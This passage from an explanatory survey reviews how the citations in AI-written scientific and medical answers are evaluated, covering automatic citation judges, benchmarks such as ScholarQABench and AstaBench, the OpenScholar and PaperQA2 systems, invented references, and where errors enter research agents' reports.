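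Automatic judges often don't see the context. In *AttributionBench*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2024) gave their judges only the claim and the evidence, because adding the question and the rest of the answer did not improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it. That may be the best choice on average, but a judge with only those two texts could easily accept the mouse study as support. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* reports a similar error in drafts of updated lymphoma guidelines, where Gemini often presented early-phase results as the standard of care.

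A number that appears only in a table causes a different problem. Software that converts an article to plain text can separate the number from its row and column headings, so the judge sees an 8 without knowing what it measures. A judge with the whole table may still be too strict. *MCiteBench* (2025), a benchmark in which the evidence can be a paragraph, an image or a table, gives its top score only to statements "almost identical" to the evidence, and no sentence is almost identical to a table cell. Rashkin and colleagues also had people judge descriptions of tables, but allowed inferences from the table and its title.

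A model may also cite a review article for a result that the review took from a trial. The citation passes the test because the review does contain the result, but the review may have copied it wrongly. In *Peer-reviewed by human experts*, specialists who assessed an AI-written survey of research found that the survey depended on such secondary sources.

Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Gradients*, call a source first-degree if it provides the evidence itself and second-degree if it cites another work for it. They built a reading tool that uses GPT-5.1 to label excerpts by degree and by whether they support or contradict the claim. In a preliminary check, the support and contradiction labels were largely accurate, but the results for the degree labels were mixed. Fifteen readers rewrote claims to fit the evidence, once with this tool and once with a chatbot loaded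 with the same papers. An outside reviewer gave the rewritten claims an average grade of 4.00 with the tool and 2.87 with the chatbot. The experiment compared complete tools, so it does not show how much the degree labels helped.

An abstract can omit a caveat that the article states, for instance that blood pressure fell only in patients who also ate less salt. A judge that receives only the abstract will then accept a claim that leaves out the caveat, while a careful reader of the article would reject it. Judges often receive only the abstract because search systems have far more abstracts than full articles. One scholarly search service that research assistants use covers over 100 million abstracts but the full text of only 11.7 million papers.

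### Medical answers

Wu and colleagues used SourceCheckup to test five models on medical questions in January 2024. They took 400 pages each from the Mayo Clinic's website for patients, the doctors' reference UpToDate and the Reddit forum r/AskDocs. GPT-4 wrote a question from each page, and the team asked each model to answer all 1,200 questions and list its sources. GPT-4 then checked every statement in an answer against every source the answer listed, more than 40,000 pairs. A statement counted as supported if at least one source supported it.

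| Model | Links that worked | Statements with support | Answers with support for every statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 99.2% | 69.4% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4 | 69.2% | 42.2% | 22.7% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62.1% | 25.2% | 13.7% |
| Mistral Medium | 53.6% | 21.9% | 12.4% |
| Gemini Pro | 41.3% | 14.3% | 7.6% |

Web search almost eliminated broken links, but nearly a third of the statements still had no support. The sources GPT-4 found were mostly relevant, since only 4% of its working links supported nothing in the answer. Without search, that share ranged from 44% to 68% across models. In ALCE's terms, GPT-4 with search had more of a problem with recall than with precision.

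Part of the problem was that GPT-4 with search listed no sources in over 20% of its answers, even though the prompt asked for them. Among the answers that did list sources, at least two-thirds had every statement supported. Unsupported statements also seem to cluster in the same answers. If each statement independently had a 69.4% chance of being supported, only about 11% of answers with six statements, the average number, would be fully supported.

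The rate of full support also depended on the questions. GPT-4 with search fully supported close to 80% of its answers to questions from the Mayo Clinic's pages, but only about 30% of its answers to questions from Reddit, which are more open-ended and often need several sources.

To check GPT-4 as a judge, three doctors assessed 284 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4 agreed with their majority verdict on 88% of the pairs, while the doctors agreed with one another on 85%. This comparison slightly favors GPT-4, because a majority verdict is more stable than one doctor's opinion. GPT-4 agreed with the individual doctors 81%, 85% and 88% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. Doctors also reviewed 110 statements that GPT-4 had written using search and that the judge had found unsupported. They confirmed 105 of those verdicts, but this check didn't measure how many unsupported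 statements the judge had accepted.

### How often judges are wrong

Judges do worse on harder material. AttributionBench (Li et al.) combines seven earlier datasets in which people decided whether evidence supported a claim. Half the claims in each test set were supported and half were not, so guessing would score about 50. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims, on four of the datasets.

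| Judge | Experts' questions (ExpertQA) | Answers from search engines | Short factual questions | Long explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, reasoning before it answers | 59.2 | 71.7 | 82.2 | 80.2 |
| GPT-3.5, after training on the task | 61.1 | 82.0 | 83.9 | 83.9 |
| FLAN-T5 11B, after training on the task | 61.8 | 81.7 | 83.4 | 86.9 |

ExpertQA, whose questions come from specialists in many fields, is the closest of the four to scientific use, and all three judges did only slightly better than guessing on it. GPT-4 was also more likely to accept an unsupported claim (about 53% of the time) than to reject a supported one (about 28%).

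Errors of this size distort a benchmark. The recall that a judge reports is

measured recall = r × a + (1 − r) × b

where r is the true recall, a is the share of supported claims that the judge accepts and b is the share of unsupported claims that it accepts. With a = 0.72 and b = 0.53, a system with a true recall of 50% gets a score of about 62%, and one with a true recall of 90% gets about 70%. The ranking is right, but a difference of 40 points has shrunk to 8. With few questions, chance could easily reverse it.

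Li and colleagues examined more than 300 errors by GPT-3.5. In over 66% of them, the model missed a detail, such as a number or an event, or failed to draw an inference that people make easily. Another 26.8% arose because the annotators saw the whole web page but the model saw only an extract. Those cases are partly a fault of the test, since the model may have judged the extract correctly.

These judges are now old, and a more recent checker did very well on a narrower task. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote 270 cardiology reviews with web search. Between 11.5% and 29.6% of each model's references had a problem. In 77% of these cases a valid PubMed identifier led to a different article, and only 0.6% were entirely fabricated. In a sample of 270 references that experts had assessed, an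 automatic checker found 60 of the 62 faulty ones and passed 98.6% of the sound ones. But comparing an identifier with a title is much easier than deciding whether a trial's results support a sentence, so this result doesn't show that models have improved as much at judging support.

Finding the right source for a claim is a different task. *CiteME* (2024) tests whether language models can identify the work cited in passages from recent machine learning papers. It concluded that the models of the time could not reliably link scientific claims to their sources. Human experts found the expected paper 69.7% of the time. Their misses suggest that the test is strict as well as difficult, since a claim may have more than one suitable source.

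### References known only by title

A model judge sometimes has no text from the cited paper to read. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) introduced more than 2,400 problems for AI research assistants. One part, ScholarQA-CS2, asks for long answers to real questions about computer science, such as how researchers usually evaluate diversity in recommendation systems. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gives each answer four scores, including citation recall and citation precision, and the final score is their average.

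Research agents usually supply an excerpt from each source, but ordinary chatbots often give only a title. An agent may also lack the text because of copyright. The judge is told to count a reference with only a title as supporting the claim if the title looks relevant to it. Such a reference earns half credit, according to *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026).

Suppose an answer makes 20 claims. Ten have excerpts, and the excerpts support eight of them. The other ten have only titles, all of which look relevant. If each title-only claim gets half credit, recall is (8 + 5)/20, or 65%. Reading the ten articles could show that the true figure is anywhere from 40% to 90%.

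The rule is generous to a system that gives only titles. If they all look relevant, the system gets 50% for both citation scores, which adds 25 points out of 100 to its final score even though no one has read a source. A system whose excerpts support 70% of its claims, with 70% precision, gets 35 points for the same two scores. Galactica could generate fitting titles for papers that did not exist, and a test of relevance alone would not exclude them. The rule is also harsh on a system that correctly cites paywalled articles, because it can never earn more than half the citation points.

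There is a reasonable case for giving half credit to references whose text nobody could check. Giving them no credit would penalise systems for publishers' licences, and leaving them out of the calculation would mean that withholding the text of weak citations could keep them from lowering a system's score. But half credit is a guess about whether the references support the claims, and the score presents it as a measurement. A benchmark could instead report the share of claims that nobody could check, along with the lowest and highest possible scores.

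Hwang and colleagues also compared the benchmark's final scores with the preferences of five experts, who ranked reports from six systems. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was only 0.25 for individual questions, but at least 0.40 for systems' average scores. The experts agreed with each other on only 55% of comparisons, so the judge's errors don't fully explain a low correlation. The team concluded that overall preferences can help validate a ranking of systems, but testing a citation score requires experts to assess the citations themselves.

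### What expert readers prefer

SciArena provides a much larger set of preferences. On this website, researchers ask a question about the literature, read two answers that different models wrote from the same retrieved papers, and vote for the better one. In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed 20,832 votes collected in an initial phase from 102 researchers who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers.

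To see what voters valued, the team used a statistical model to estimate how each feature of an answer relates to its chance of winning, after allowing for which language model wrote it. A positive coefficient means answers with more of the feature tended to win. The team compared the results with those from Search Arena, a similar site for general questions.

| Feature of the answer | SciArena | Search Arena |
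|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.039 | 0.209 |
| Supporting citations | 0.155 | 0.29 |
| Irrelevant citations (in SciArena, also contradicting ones) | −0.154 | 0.27 |
| Length | 0.141 | 0.33 |

Search Arena users favoured citations whether or not they supported the text. The researchers who voted on SciArena favoured supporting citations and marked answers down for irrelevant ones, and the number of citations made little difference. These results are encouraging for training models on expert votes, but they are a reason to avoid training on votes from the general public.

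The evidence has two weaknesses. A language model, o4-mini, classified which citations were supporting, so its errors affect the coefficients. The relation may also be indirect, because models that cite well may also explain well, and a voter could reward the explanation without opening any of the papers.

Models are poor at predicting these votes. In a test on 2,000 votes, the best model, OpenAI's o3, chose the answer the researcher preferred 65.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A second expert agreed with the first about 82% of the time. A model's overall verdict on two scientific answers is therefore a weak substitute for an expert's. This result does not measure how well o3 checks citations, because preference depends on clarity and coverage as well as support.

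### Objections to yes-or-no verdicts

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, argue that entailment is a poor proxy for citation quality, whether the judge uses two labels or three. They want judges to see the question, the whole answer and everything the system retrieved, as well as the cited source. With this context, a judge could detect, for example, that a system cited a news report when the original trial was among its search results. It would also be more likely to assess the mouse study correctly. The paper's automatic scores correlate strongly with human ratings of citations.

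The usual test also ignores where a citation appears within a sentence. If a model swaps the two references in "Dorvapine lowers blood pressure (A) and can cause a dry cough (B)", ALCE still gives full marks, because A and B together entail the sentence and both are needed. *ALiiCE* (2024) compares each citation only with the part of the sentence it covers, so the swapped version would fail.

The most common complaint is about partial support. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their entailment model cannot detect it, so their precision scores are lower than those of human raters. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) let human annotators choose full, partial or no support, but counted a partly supporting citation towards precision only if the sentence needed several sources together.

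Li and colleagues kept two labels because the datasets they combined used incompatible schemes, and reducing them all to "attributable" or "not attributable" made comparison possible. Finer scales also create new disagreements. When Yeginbergen and colleagues had people and GPT-5.4 rate support from 1 to 5, the most frequent disagreement was between 1 and 2, both of which meant no support.

Splitting sentences into small claims removes much of the need for a middle category between supported and unsupported, because a half-supported sentence often contains one supported claim and one unsupported one. Splitting doesn't help when a claim's scope is the difficulty, as in the mouse example. A yes-or-no verdict on each small claim is therefore workable for scientific answers if the judge also sees the question and the surrounding text.

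### Objections to model judges

A model that checks citations may favour text from its own family. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-4 reached about 85% accuracy on answers from Microsoft's New Bing, which was based on GPT-4, and cautions that this may have biased the result. Wu and colleagues looked for this bias and did not find it. Their GPT-4 judge agreed with doctors on 88% of pairs from GPT-4's answers and 89% of pairs from Claude's. The Claude sample had only 100 pairs, so the test could have missed a small bias.

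Supporters of model judges also point out that human annotation is slow and costly. Li and colleagues cite a rate of about 15 examples an hour. At that rate, one person would need more than 2,600 hours to check the 40,000 pairs in the SourceCheckup study, and medical questions need people whose time is expensive.

A judge becomes less trustworthy once developers use it to improve a system. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic citation recall. On one set of questions, recall rose from 75.3% to 83.9% by the automatic score, but only from 74.7% to 79.3% by human ratings. Almost half of the apparent gain came from choosing answers that the judge wrongly accepted. The size of the effect varies, since on another set recall rose by 10.2 points by the automatic score and 8.9 by human ratings. Developers who use one judge's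 scores to select answers or train a model should have people check a sample of the final answers, or at least use a different judge to check them.

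## Answering from retrieved papers

A system that searches the literature before it writes can avoid inventing references by citing only papers it has retrieved. It still has to find the right papers and link each claim to the passage that supports it. OpenScholar, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is a well-documented attempt to do both. Asai, He and colleagues first described it in a preprint, *OpenScholar* (2024), and *Nature* published the final paper in February 2026.

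### How OpenScholar builds an answer

Asai and colleagues summarise the process as

(y, C) = G(x, R(x, D))

where x is the question, D the collection of papers, R the retriever, G the language model that writes, y the answer and C its citations. Each citation in C points to a particular retrieved passage.

The collection holds 45 million open-access papers published up to October 2024. The team split their text into 250-word blocks and added the paper's title to each, which produced 234 million passages. For the tests described below, they used an earlier version that ended in January 2023.

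OpenScholar searches for passages in three places. A retriever trained on scientific text picks the 100 passages in the collection whose vectors are closest to the question's. The language model turns the question into keywords for Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine. For each keyword, the system takes the abstracts of the ten most cited papers. A web search limited to academic sites adds ten results, with the full text of open-access papers and only the abstracts of others.

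The search can return hundreds of passages, many of little use. The retriever compares vectors that it computed separately for the question and the passage, so it can miss how the two relate. A second network, the reranker, therefore processes the question and a passage together and scores the passage's relevance. The system also considers citation counts and accepts at most three passages per paper. For questions that need several papers, it gives the ten best passages to the language model.

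The model writes a draft with markers that link sentences to passages, then writes up to three comments on it. In one example, the model comments that the answer covers only one type of task and should include results from others. When the model comments that material is missing, it also writes a new search query. The system runs the search and adds the passages it finds to the original ones. The model then revises the draft for each comment in turn.

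Finally, the same model checks for claims that need a citation but lack one, and adds citations from the retrieved passages. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that answers can still contain errors and unsupported statements, particularly when the model is small.

Any capable language model can do the writing. The team tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and their own OpenScholar-8B, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that they trained on examples of the process. Llama 3.1 70B generated these examples from the abstracts of 10,000 papers, then filtered the results. In about a fifth of cases, it rated the first draft above the final version because revision had introduced repetition or changed too much.

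### PaperQA2's design

OpenScholar follows a largely fixed sequence, whereas in PaperQA2, an agent from the research organisation FutureHouse, a language model decides what to do next. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes the agent's four tools, which search for papers, gather evidence from them, follow citations to and from papers it has already found, and write an answer. If a search returns little of use, the agent can change the keywords and try again.

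OpenScholar gives the writing model the original passages, whereas PaperQA2 first has a model summarise each passage for the question and score its relevance, then draws on the best summaries to write the answer. This lets the agent work through much more text for each question, but a summary can introduce an error before the writing begins.

The agent can also reply that it has insufficient information. Skarlinski and colleagues tested the agent, PaperQA2, on LitQA2, a set of 248 multiple-choice questions whose answers appear in the body of a paper but not in its abstract. PaperQA2 answered 66.0% of all questions correctly and declined to answer 21.9%. It got 85.2% of the questions it attempted right. People who had or were studying for a doctorate in biology or a related science were given about a week and could use any online tool. They got 67.7% of all questions right, and 73.8% of those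 they attempted. The agent found about as many answers as the experts but gave fewer wrong ones.

### ScholarQABench and its scoring

Multiple-choice questions about single findings are unlike a literature review, so Asai and colleagues built ScholarQABench. It has 2,967 expert-written questions in computer science, biomedicine, neuroscience and physics that are meant to require several papers to answer. It also includes three older sets of questions about single papers.

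How the benchmark scores an answer depends on the material available for each question:

- For 100 computer science questions, experts listed the points a good answer should contain, 4.4 per question on average. A version of GPT-4o marks answers against these lists. The listed points account for 60% of the score, and general features such as length, expertise and use of citations account for the other 40%.
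- For 108 questions in several fields, experts wrote complete answers, which took them about an hour each. A judge model rates the organisation, relevance and coverage of a system's answer, and human experts compare it with the expert's.
- The other 2,759 questions, in biomedicine and neuroscience, have no reference answers, so the benchmark scores only the citations.

The citation score is an F1 that combines citation recall and citation precision.

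The score for computer science depends partly on who wrote the list. Two experts each wrote lists for the same ten questions, and the team compared four systems' scores under each expert's lists. The correlation was 0.79 with the general features included and 0.60 without them. The experts also often asked for background that the question did not strictly require. Language models are good at producing background, so the lists may favour them over systems that answer more directly.

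### What retrieval improved

The table compares GPT-4o at three levels of support with OpenScholar-8B and PaperQA2. Correctness is scored out of 100, and the last column shows the estimated cost of answering a computer science question.

| System | Correctness, computer science | Citation F1, computer science | Citation F1, biomedicine | Citation F1, neuroscience | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
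| GPT-4o alone | 45.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | $0.006 |
| GPT-4o with simple retrieval | 52.4 | 31.1 | 36.3 | 21.9 | $0.01 |
| GPT-4o in OpenScholar | 57.7 | 39.5 | 51.5 | 43.5 | $0.05 |
| OpenScholar-8B | 51.1 | 47.9 | 50.8 | 56.8 | $0.003 |
| PaperQA2 | 45.6 | 48.0 | 56.7 | 56.0 | $0.30–2.30 |

OpenScholar-8B scored 6.1 points higher on correctness than GPT-4o alone and 5.5 points higher than PaperQA2. Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026), a press release for the final paper, gives the same margins as percentages and describes OpenScholar's citation accuracy as similar to that of human experts. That is a relative claim, since an F1 of about 48 leaves a lot of room for improvement. The scoring is somewhat strict, however, because it can penalise a sentence whose supporting citation is in an adjacent sentence.

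PaperQA2 matched OpenScholar-8B on citations in computer science and beat it in biomedicine, but cost at least a hundred times as much. It might have done even better if Asai and colleagues had had access to the licensed papers that its developers could use.

The reranker contributed most to citation quality. When the team removed it, the citation score in computer science fell from 47.9 to 28.2 for OpenScholar-8B and from 39.5 to 22.9 for OpenScholar with GPT-4o. Removing self-criticism lowered the GPT-4o version's score to 31.0 but slightly raised OpenScholar-8B's, to 50.2. Without the final citation check, the GPT-4o version's score fell by about nine points and OpenScholar-8B's by about four.

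Without retrieval, GPT-4o's citation scores were near zero because it invented most of its sources, and the abstracts of the real papers it cited usually did not support its answers. It invented 78.7% of its sources in computer science and 94.8% in biomedicine, though the paper's summary gives a range of 78–90%. OpenScholar-8B invented no papers.

These rates are far higher than the 19.9% that Linardon and colleagues found when GPT-4o wrote psychiatric literature reviews. The questions in ScholarQABench may concern more specialised work, for which a model has fewer titles to recall. The 78–90% figure therefore applies to one model on one set of tasks, not to answers without retrieval in general.

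### What the experts preferred

Sixteen experts compared answers from the three systems with the 108 expert-written answers, without judging any questions they had written themselves.

| System | Expert preferred the system's answer | Tie | Expert preferred the human answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 31.9% | 13.8% | 54.2% |
| OpenScholar-8B | 50.8% | 12.3% | 36.9% |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70.0% | 6.8% | 23.2% |

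Length may explain some of the experts' preference for OpenScholar's answers, which were at least twice as long as the human ones, but it was not the main reason. When the team had GPT-4o shorten 50 OpenScholar answers to about the length of an expert's, the experts still preferred the shortened answer or called it a tie in 75% of cases.

The preferences are weaker evidence about accuracy. The experts spent about five minutes on each comparison, which is too little to check many references. In a sample of 59 written explanations, 29% mentioned coverage and only 9% mentioned citations. Asai and colleagues say the experts may have paid more attention to overall writing quality than to whether the facts and citations were correct. The experts also rewarded broad coverage, which is easier for a system that searches hundreds of millions of passages than for a researcher with only an hour.

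### Newer models with and without search

The version of GPT-4o in these tests dates from May 2024, and newer models recall references much better. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) gave GPT-5.5 the title, abstract and other details of 1,000 published papers and asked for 20 relevant references for each paper. The model had no search tools. They then used software to search four databases for each reference.

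| Reasoning effort | Matched a record | Possible match | No acceptable match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 78.3% | 9.4% | 12.4% |
| High | 84.8% | 8.5% | 6.8% |

A reference without a match may still be real. Mobini and colleagues also set an easier task in one respect, because an abstract gives a model more information than a question does. Their rates therefore do not measure exactly how much GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-4o. They also did not check whether the references were relevant. At low effort, the average match rate ranged from 53.3% to 85.6% across fields, so a researcher in a poorly covered field would still need to look up every reference.

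Some open models have become more likely to include invented references in their answers when they cannot search. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), a study of research-level mathematics, found that models such as DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 cite far more references than their 2025 predecessors. The number of invented references per answer therefore rose, even in cases where their share of all references did not. The paper conjectures that developers now train models with search tools and reward them for citing what they find, so the models continue to cite when they have no tools. The same pattern appears in three model families, which is consistent with this explanation.

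Access to search does not always prevent agents from inventing references either. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026) tested seven research agents on one narrow topic and checked every reference by hand. Five agents, including those based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, invented none, but Qwen3.7-Plus invented 27 of its 60 references and GLM-5.2 invented 20 of 69. OpenScholar avoids this because its markers point to stored passages, whereas an agent that writes its references as ordinary text can include one it never retrieved.

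### When the search misses the right paper

The agents that cited only real papers still missed many of the relevant ones. Romanov and colleagues took a 2006 review of how calcium binds to troponin C, a protein in heart muscle, and asked each agent to find the original experiments and extract their measurements. The review had used 19 papers. In five attempts, Claude Opus 4.8 found an average of 53.7% of them, GPT-5.5 found 38.9% and Edison, an agent built for searching the literature, found 29.5%. Opus's results ranged from 37% to 74% across attempts with the same prompt.

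Finding the papers was much harder for the models than reading them. When Romanov and colleagues supplied the articles and a detailed expert-written prompt, GPT-5.5 extracted 95.7% of the values and experimental conditions correctly. It got 90.3% on a smaller set of articles with a prompt it had written itself. It recovered only 37.1% when it also had to find the papers.

*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) compared literature searches by models and a physicist. It reports that ChatGPT Pro 5.5 listed 44 papers, only four of which the physicist had also chosen. The physicist tended to choose foundational papers in field theory, while the models chose papers closer to the cosmology in the question. Both choices may be reasonable, but a reader who sees only one list cannot tell what the other would have added.

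The same agent can also choose different sources each time. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) gave Google's research agent the same cybersecurity question ten times. The median overlap between the web addresses cited in two reports (the number both cited divided by the number at least one cited) was just over 0.01. A typical report cited 79 addresses, so two reports would have shared about two. The reports overlapped more in the organisations, geopolitical actors, known attackers and AI models they mentioned. The median overlap was 0.12 for all the things they named, but close to zero for security products, software targets and techniques. Different addresses can lead to the same document or to equally good evidence, and the study covers only one question and one agent. Still, a researcher who needs a complete set of studies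 should not rely on a single run.

Searches may also favour papers that agree with the question and miss those that disagree. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) removed the citations from passages and had models supply new ones. The human authors' citations were split equally between support, contrast and passing mention. Only about 10% of GPT-5.1's citations were contrasting, compared with a third of the originals, and live web search made almost no difference. A model judge classified the citations, so the exact figures are uncertain.

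OpenScholar's use of citation counts may make it more likely to rely on outdated results, because a recent study that overturns an old result has few citations. The experts who evaluated OpenScholar said it sometimes cited outdated or unrepresentative papers.

### When the full text is closed

OpenScholar does not use the full text of papers that require a licence, though it can still retrieve their abstracts. A system with only abstracts could answer LitQA2's questions only by guessing or from memory.

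In the test by Romanov and colleagues, 37% of the real papers that research agents cited were behind a paywall. The agents may have seen only an abstract of these papers or another author's description of the results. Romanov and colleagues suggest that limited access may partly explain why the agents missed so many papers. Edison's results are consistent with this, since 91% of the papers it cited were open and it found fewer of the expected papers than Opus or GPT-5.5. Comparing the same agent with and without subscriptions would give better evidence.

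Citations are also harder to check when a paper's full text is not openly available. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, found that almost all the works cited by research agents existed, but that 15.9% of those did not support the claim they were cited for. The language model that judged the citations, GLM-5.1, read only titles and abstracts, so it would have rejected some correct citations whose evidence is in the body of the paper.

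### How many claims in agents' reports check out

In *Cited but Not Verified* (May 2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers tested 14 models as research agents. Their 130 questions came from two general benchmarks, so the results are only indirect evidence about scientific answers. Each agent searched the web and wrote a report with links. A program then paired sentences with the pages they cited and checked whether each link worked. A language model judged whether the page was about the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the facts in it.

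| Model | Link worked | Page was relevant | Facts checked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

For the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but only 39% to 77% of claims passed the factual check. The three open models in the study did worse on most measures and often failed to produce a report with citations. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 22.6 points lower than Opus 4.5 on the factual check, so newer models were not always better.

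A claim that failed the check may still be true. The judge failed claims that the page contradicted, claims that the page did not mention, and claims that the judge was unsure about. The program may also have made the agents look worse than they were. If a passage had one link at the end, the program assigned that link to every uncited sentence before it, even if the agent had meant it only for the last one.

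For the relevance check, Onweller and colleagues cut each source to 5,000 characters, roughly 800 English words, so the judge did not always receive the whole page. They do not mention a cut for the factual check. If they used the same shortened text there, the judge would have missed any evidence past the cutoff, and the true scores would be higher than those reported.

The sample may also be smaller than it seems. The study gives the share of questions for which each model produced a cited report, and values such as 83.3% and 96.7% are impossible with 130 questions. Both are possible with 30 questions, so some models may have answered only part of the set.

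Other tests give different figures. Rao and colleagues cite results from DeepResearch Bench, one of the two sources of Onweller and colleagues' questions. In those results, the cited page supported 78% of claims for OpenAI's research agent and 94% for Claude with search. On the DRACO benchmark, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. These figures vary too much to give a single error rate for research agents. The studies agree that providing a working link to a relevant page is much easier than citing a page that supports the claim.

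Human writing also contains these errors. Skarlinski and colleagues used PaperQA2 to write encyclopedia articles about human genes, then had experts grade statements from these articles and from Wikipedia without knowing where each came from. The sources supported 86.1% of PaperQA2's cited statements and 71.2% of Wikipedia's.

### Whether more searching helps

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many times an agent could use its tools, mainly to search and open pages. The table gives the share of claims that passed the factual check.

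| Tool calls allowed | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, in which a model given many sources confuses what each contains. Asai and colleagues saw something similar on a smaller scale. Llama 3.1 8B gave worse answers with more than ten passages, while OpenScholar-8B, which they had trained for the task, still performed well with twenty.

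But the experiment does not isolate the effect of overload. An agent that searches more can also write a longer report with more specific claims, which are harder to support. Suppose a short report makes 14 claims and its sources support 11, while a long one makes 120 and its sources support 20. The supported share falls from 79% to 17%, although the number of supported claims almost doubles. The long report's reader is still worse off, with 100 unsupported claims to find instead of three, but the report's length would be as much a cause as confusion between sources.

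The size of GPT-5.4's decline also depends heavily on the scores at the two ends of the table. Its score stayed between 35% and 46% from 10 calls to 100, and the paper gives no margins of error. The score for two calls may be based on very few claims, since 11 out of 14 would produce it. Opus 4.6's steadier decline is better evidence that accuracy falls with more searching.

### Where the errors enter a report

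Many research agents consist of several agents that pass text to one another. A searcher retrieves pages and extracts or summarises them, a researcher turns this material into notes, and an orchestrator combines the notes into a report. Suppose one trial finds that dorvapine lowers blood pressure and another finds that it causes a cough. If the researcher merges the two findings into one sentence and keeps only the first reference, the final report will attribute the cough finding to the wrong trial.

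In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues traced hallucinations and citation errors in three open-source systems in August 2026. They compared each agent's sentences with the text that agent had received, rather than comparing only the final report with its sources. They called a sentence a hallucination if its inputs did not support it. Citation errors occurred when an agent relied on uncited material, left out the citation or dropped some of the references it needed. The automatic method gave the same label as human annotators for 76% of 50 test sentences.

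The next table gives the share of sampled sentences or extracts that contained a mistake.

| Task | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying extracts from one document | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summarising search results | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Writing research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Assembling the report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

AI-Q summarises all the documents from a search together, while the other two systems summarise one document at a time. This suggests that merging documents causes many of the mistakes. But the systems also use different models, and AI-Q gives the research notes to a small one, so weaker models may explain part of the difference.

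In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator, even though it made mistakes less often than the researcher. The orchestrator writes the report, whereas not everything in the researcher's notes reaches it. About 31% of the errors in the reports were hallucinations, and most of the rest were faulty or missing citations.

TrajectoryKit, which runs entirely on a small open model, failed differently, with hallucinations accounting for 95% of its final errors. Its orchestrator often invented a precise statistic and cited a source that did not contain it. Some additions of this kind may be correct facts or figures that a model learned in training, but the method cannot distinguish these from inventions because it checks only whether the agent's inputs support a sentence.

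Based on these findings, Hirsch and colleagues tried two repairs on AI-Q separately. One replaced the researcher's notes with the original extracts from the cited pages. The other added an instruction not to use information without a citation.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
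| Instruction about citations | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Both repairs require few resources and barely changed the quality of the reports. Recall rose by about five points, but each recall figure has a standard error of three to four points and the test used only 50 questions, so chance could explain much of the improvement. The evidence that using extracts improves precision is somewhat stronger, and it fits the finding that text copied from a single document is the most reliable material in the system. With either repair, about 30% of the claims that needed a citation still lacked full support from their cited sources.

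## Whether the answer came from the source it cites

A cited paper can support a statement without being its source, as when a model recalls a figure from its weights and cites a paper that happens to agree. Wallat and colleagues set three conditions for a faithful citation of a document a for a statement s:

- The document a is among those the system retrieved.
- The document a supports s.
- The document a causally affected s.

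Testing whether a source supports an answer checks only the second condition. Some systems fail the third condition by design, because they write the whole answer and then search for papers to cite. OpenScholar's final step also adds citations to finished sentences, but its model has usually already seen the passages.

### When the cited paper changes

Suppose the dorvapine trial reported a fall of 8 mmHg, the journal later corrects the figure to 3, and a librarian replaces the article in the collection with the corrected version. A model that takes the figure from the article now answers 3, but a model that recalls it from its weights still answers 8. If the second model cites the trial, a test of whether the source supports the answer will detect the mismatch. But if the system searches for a paper that matches its answer, it may cite an old review that copied the 8 before the correction.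 The answer then passes the test, even though the trial no longer supports it.

A hospital that wants to withdraw advice based on the trial can search past answers for citations of the trial, but it will miss answers in which the model took the figure of 8 from its weights and cited the review.

### Planting words in another passage

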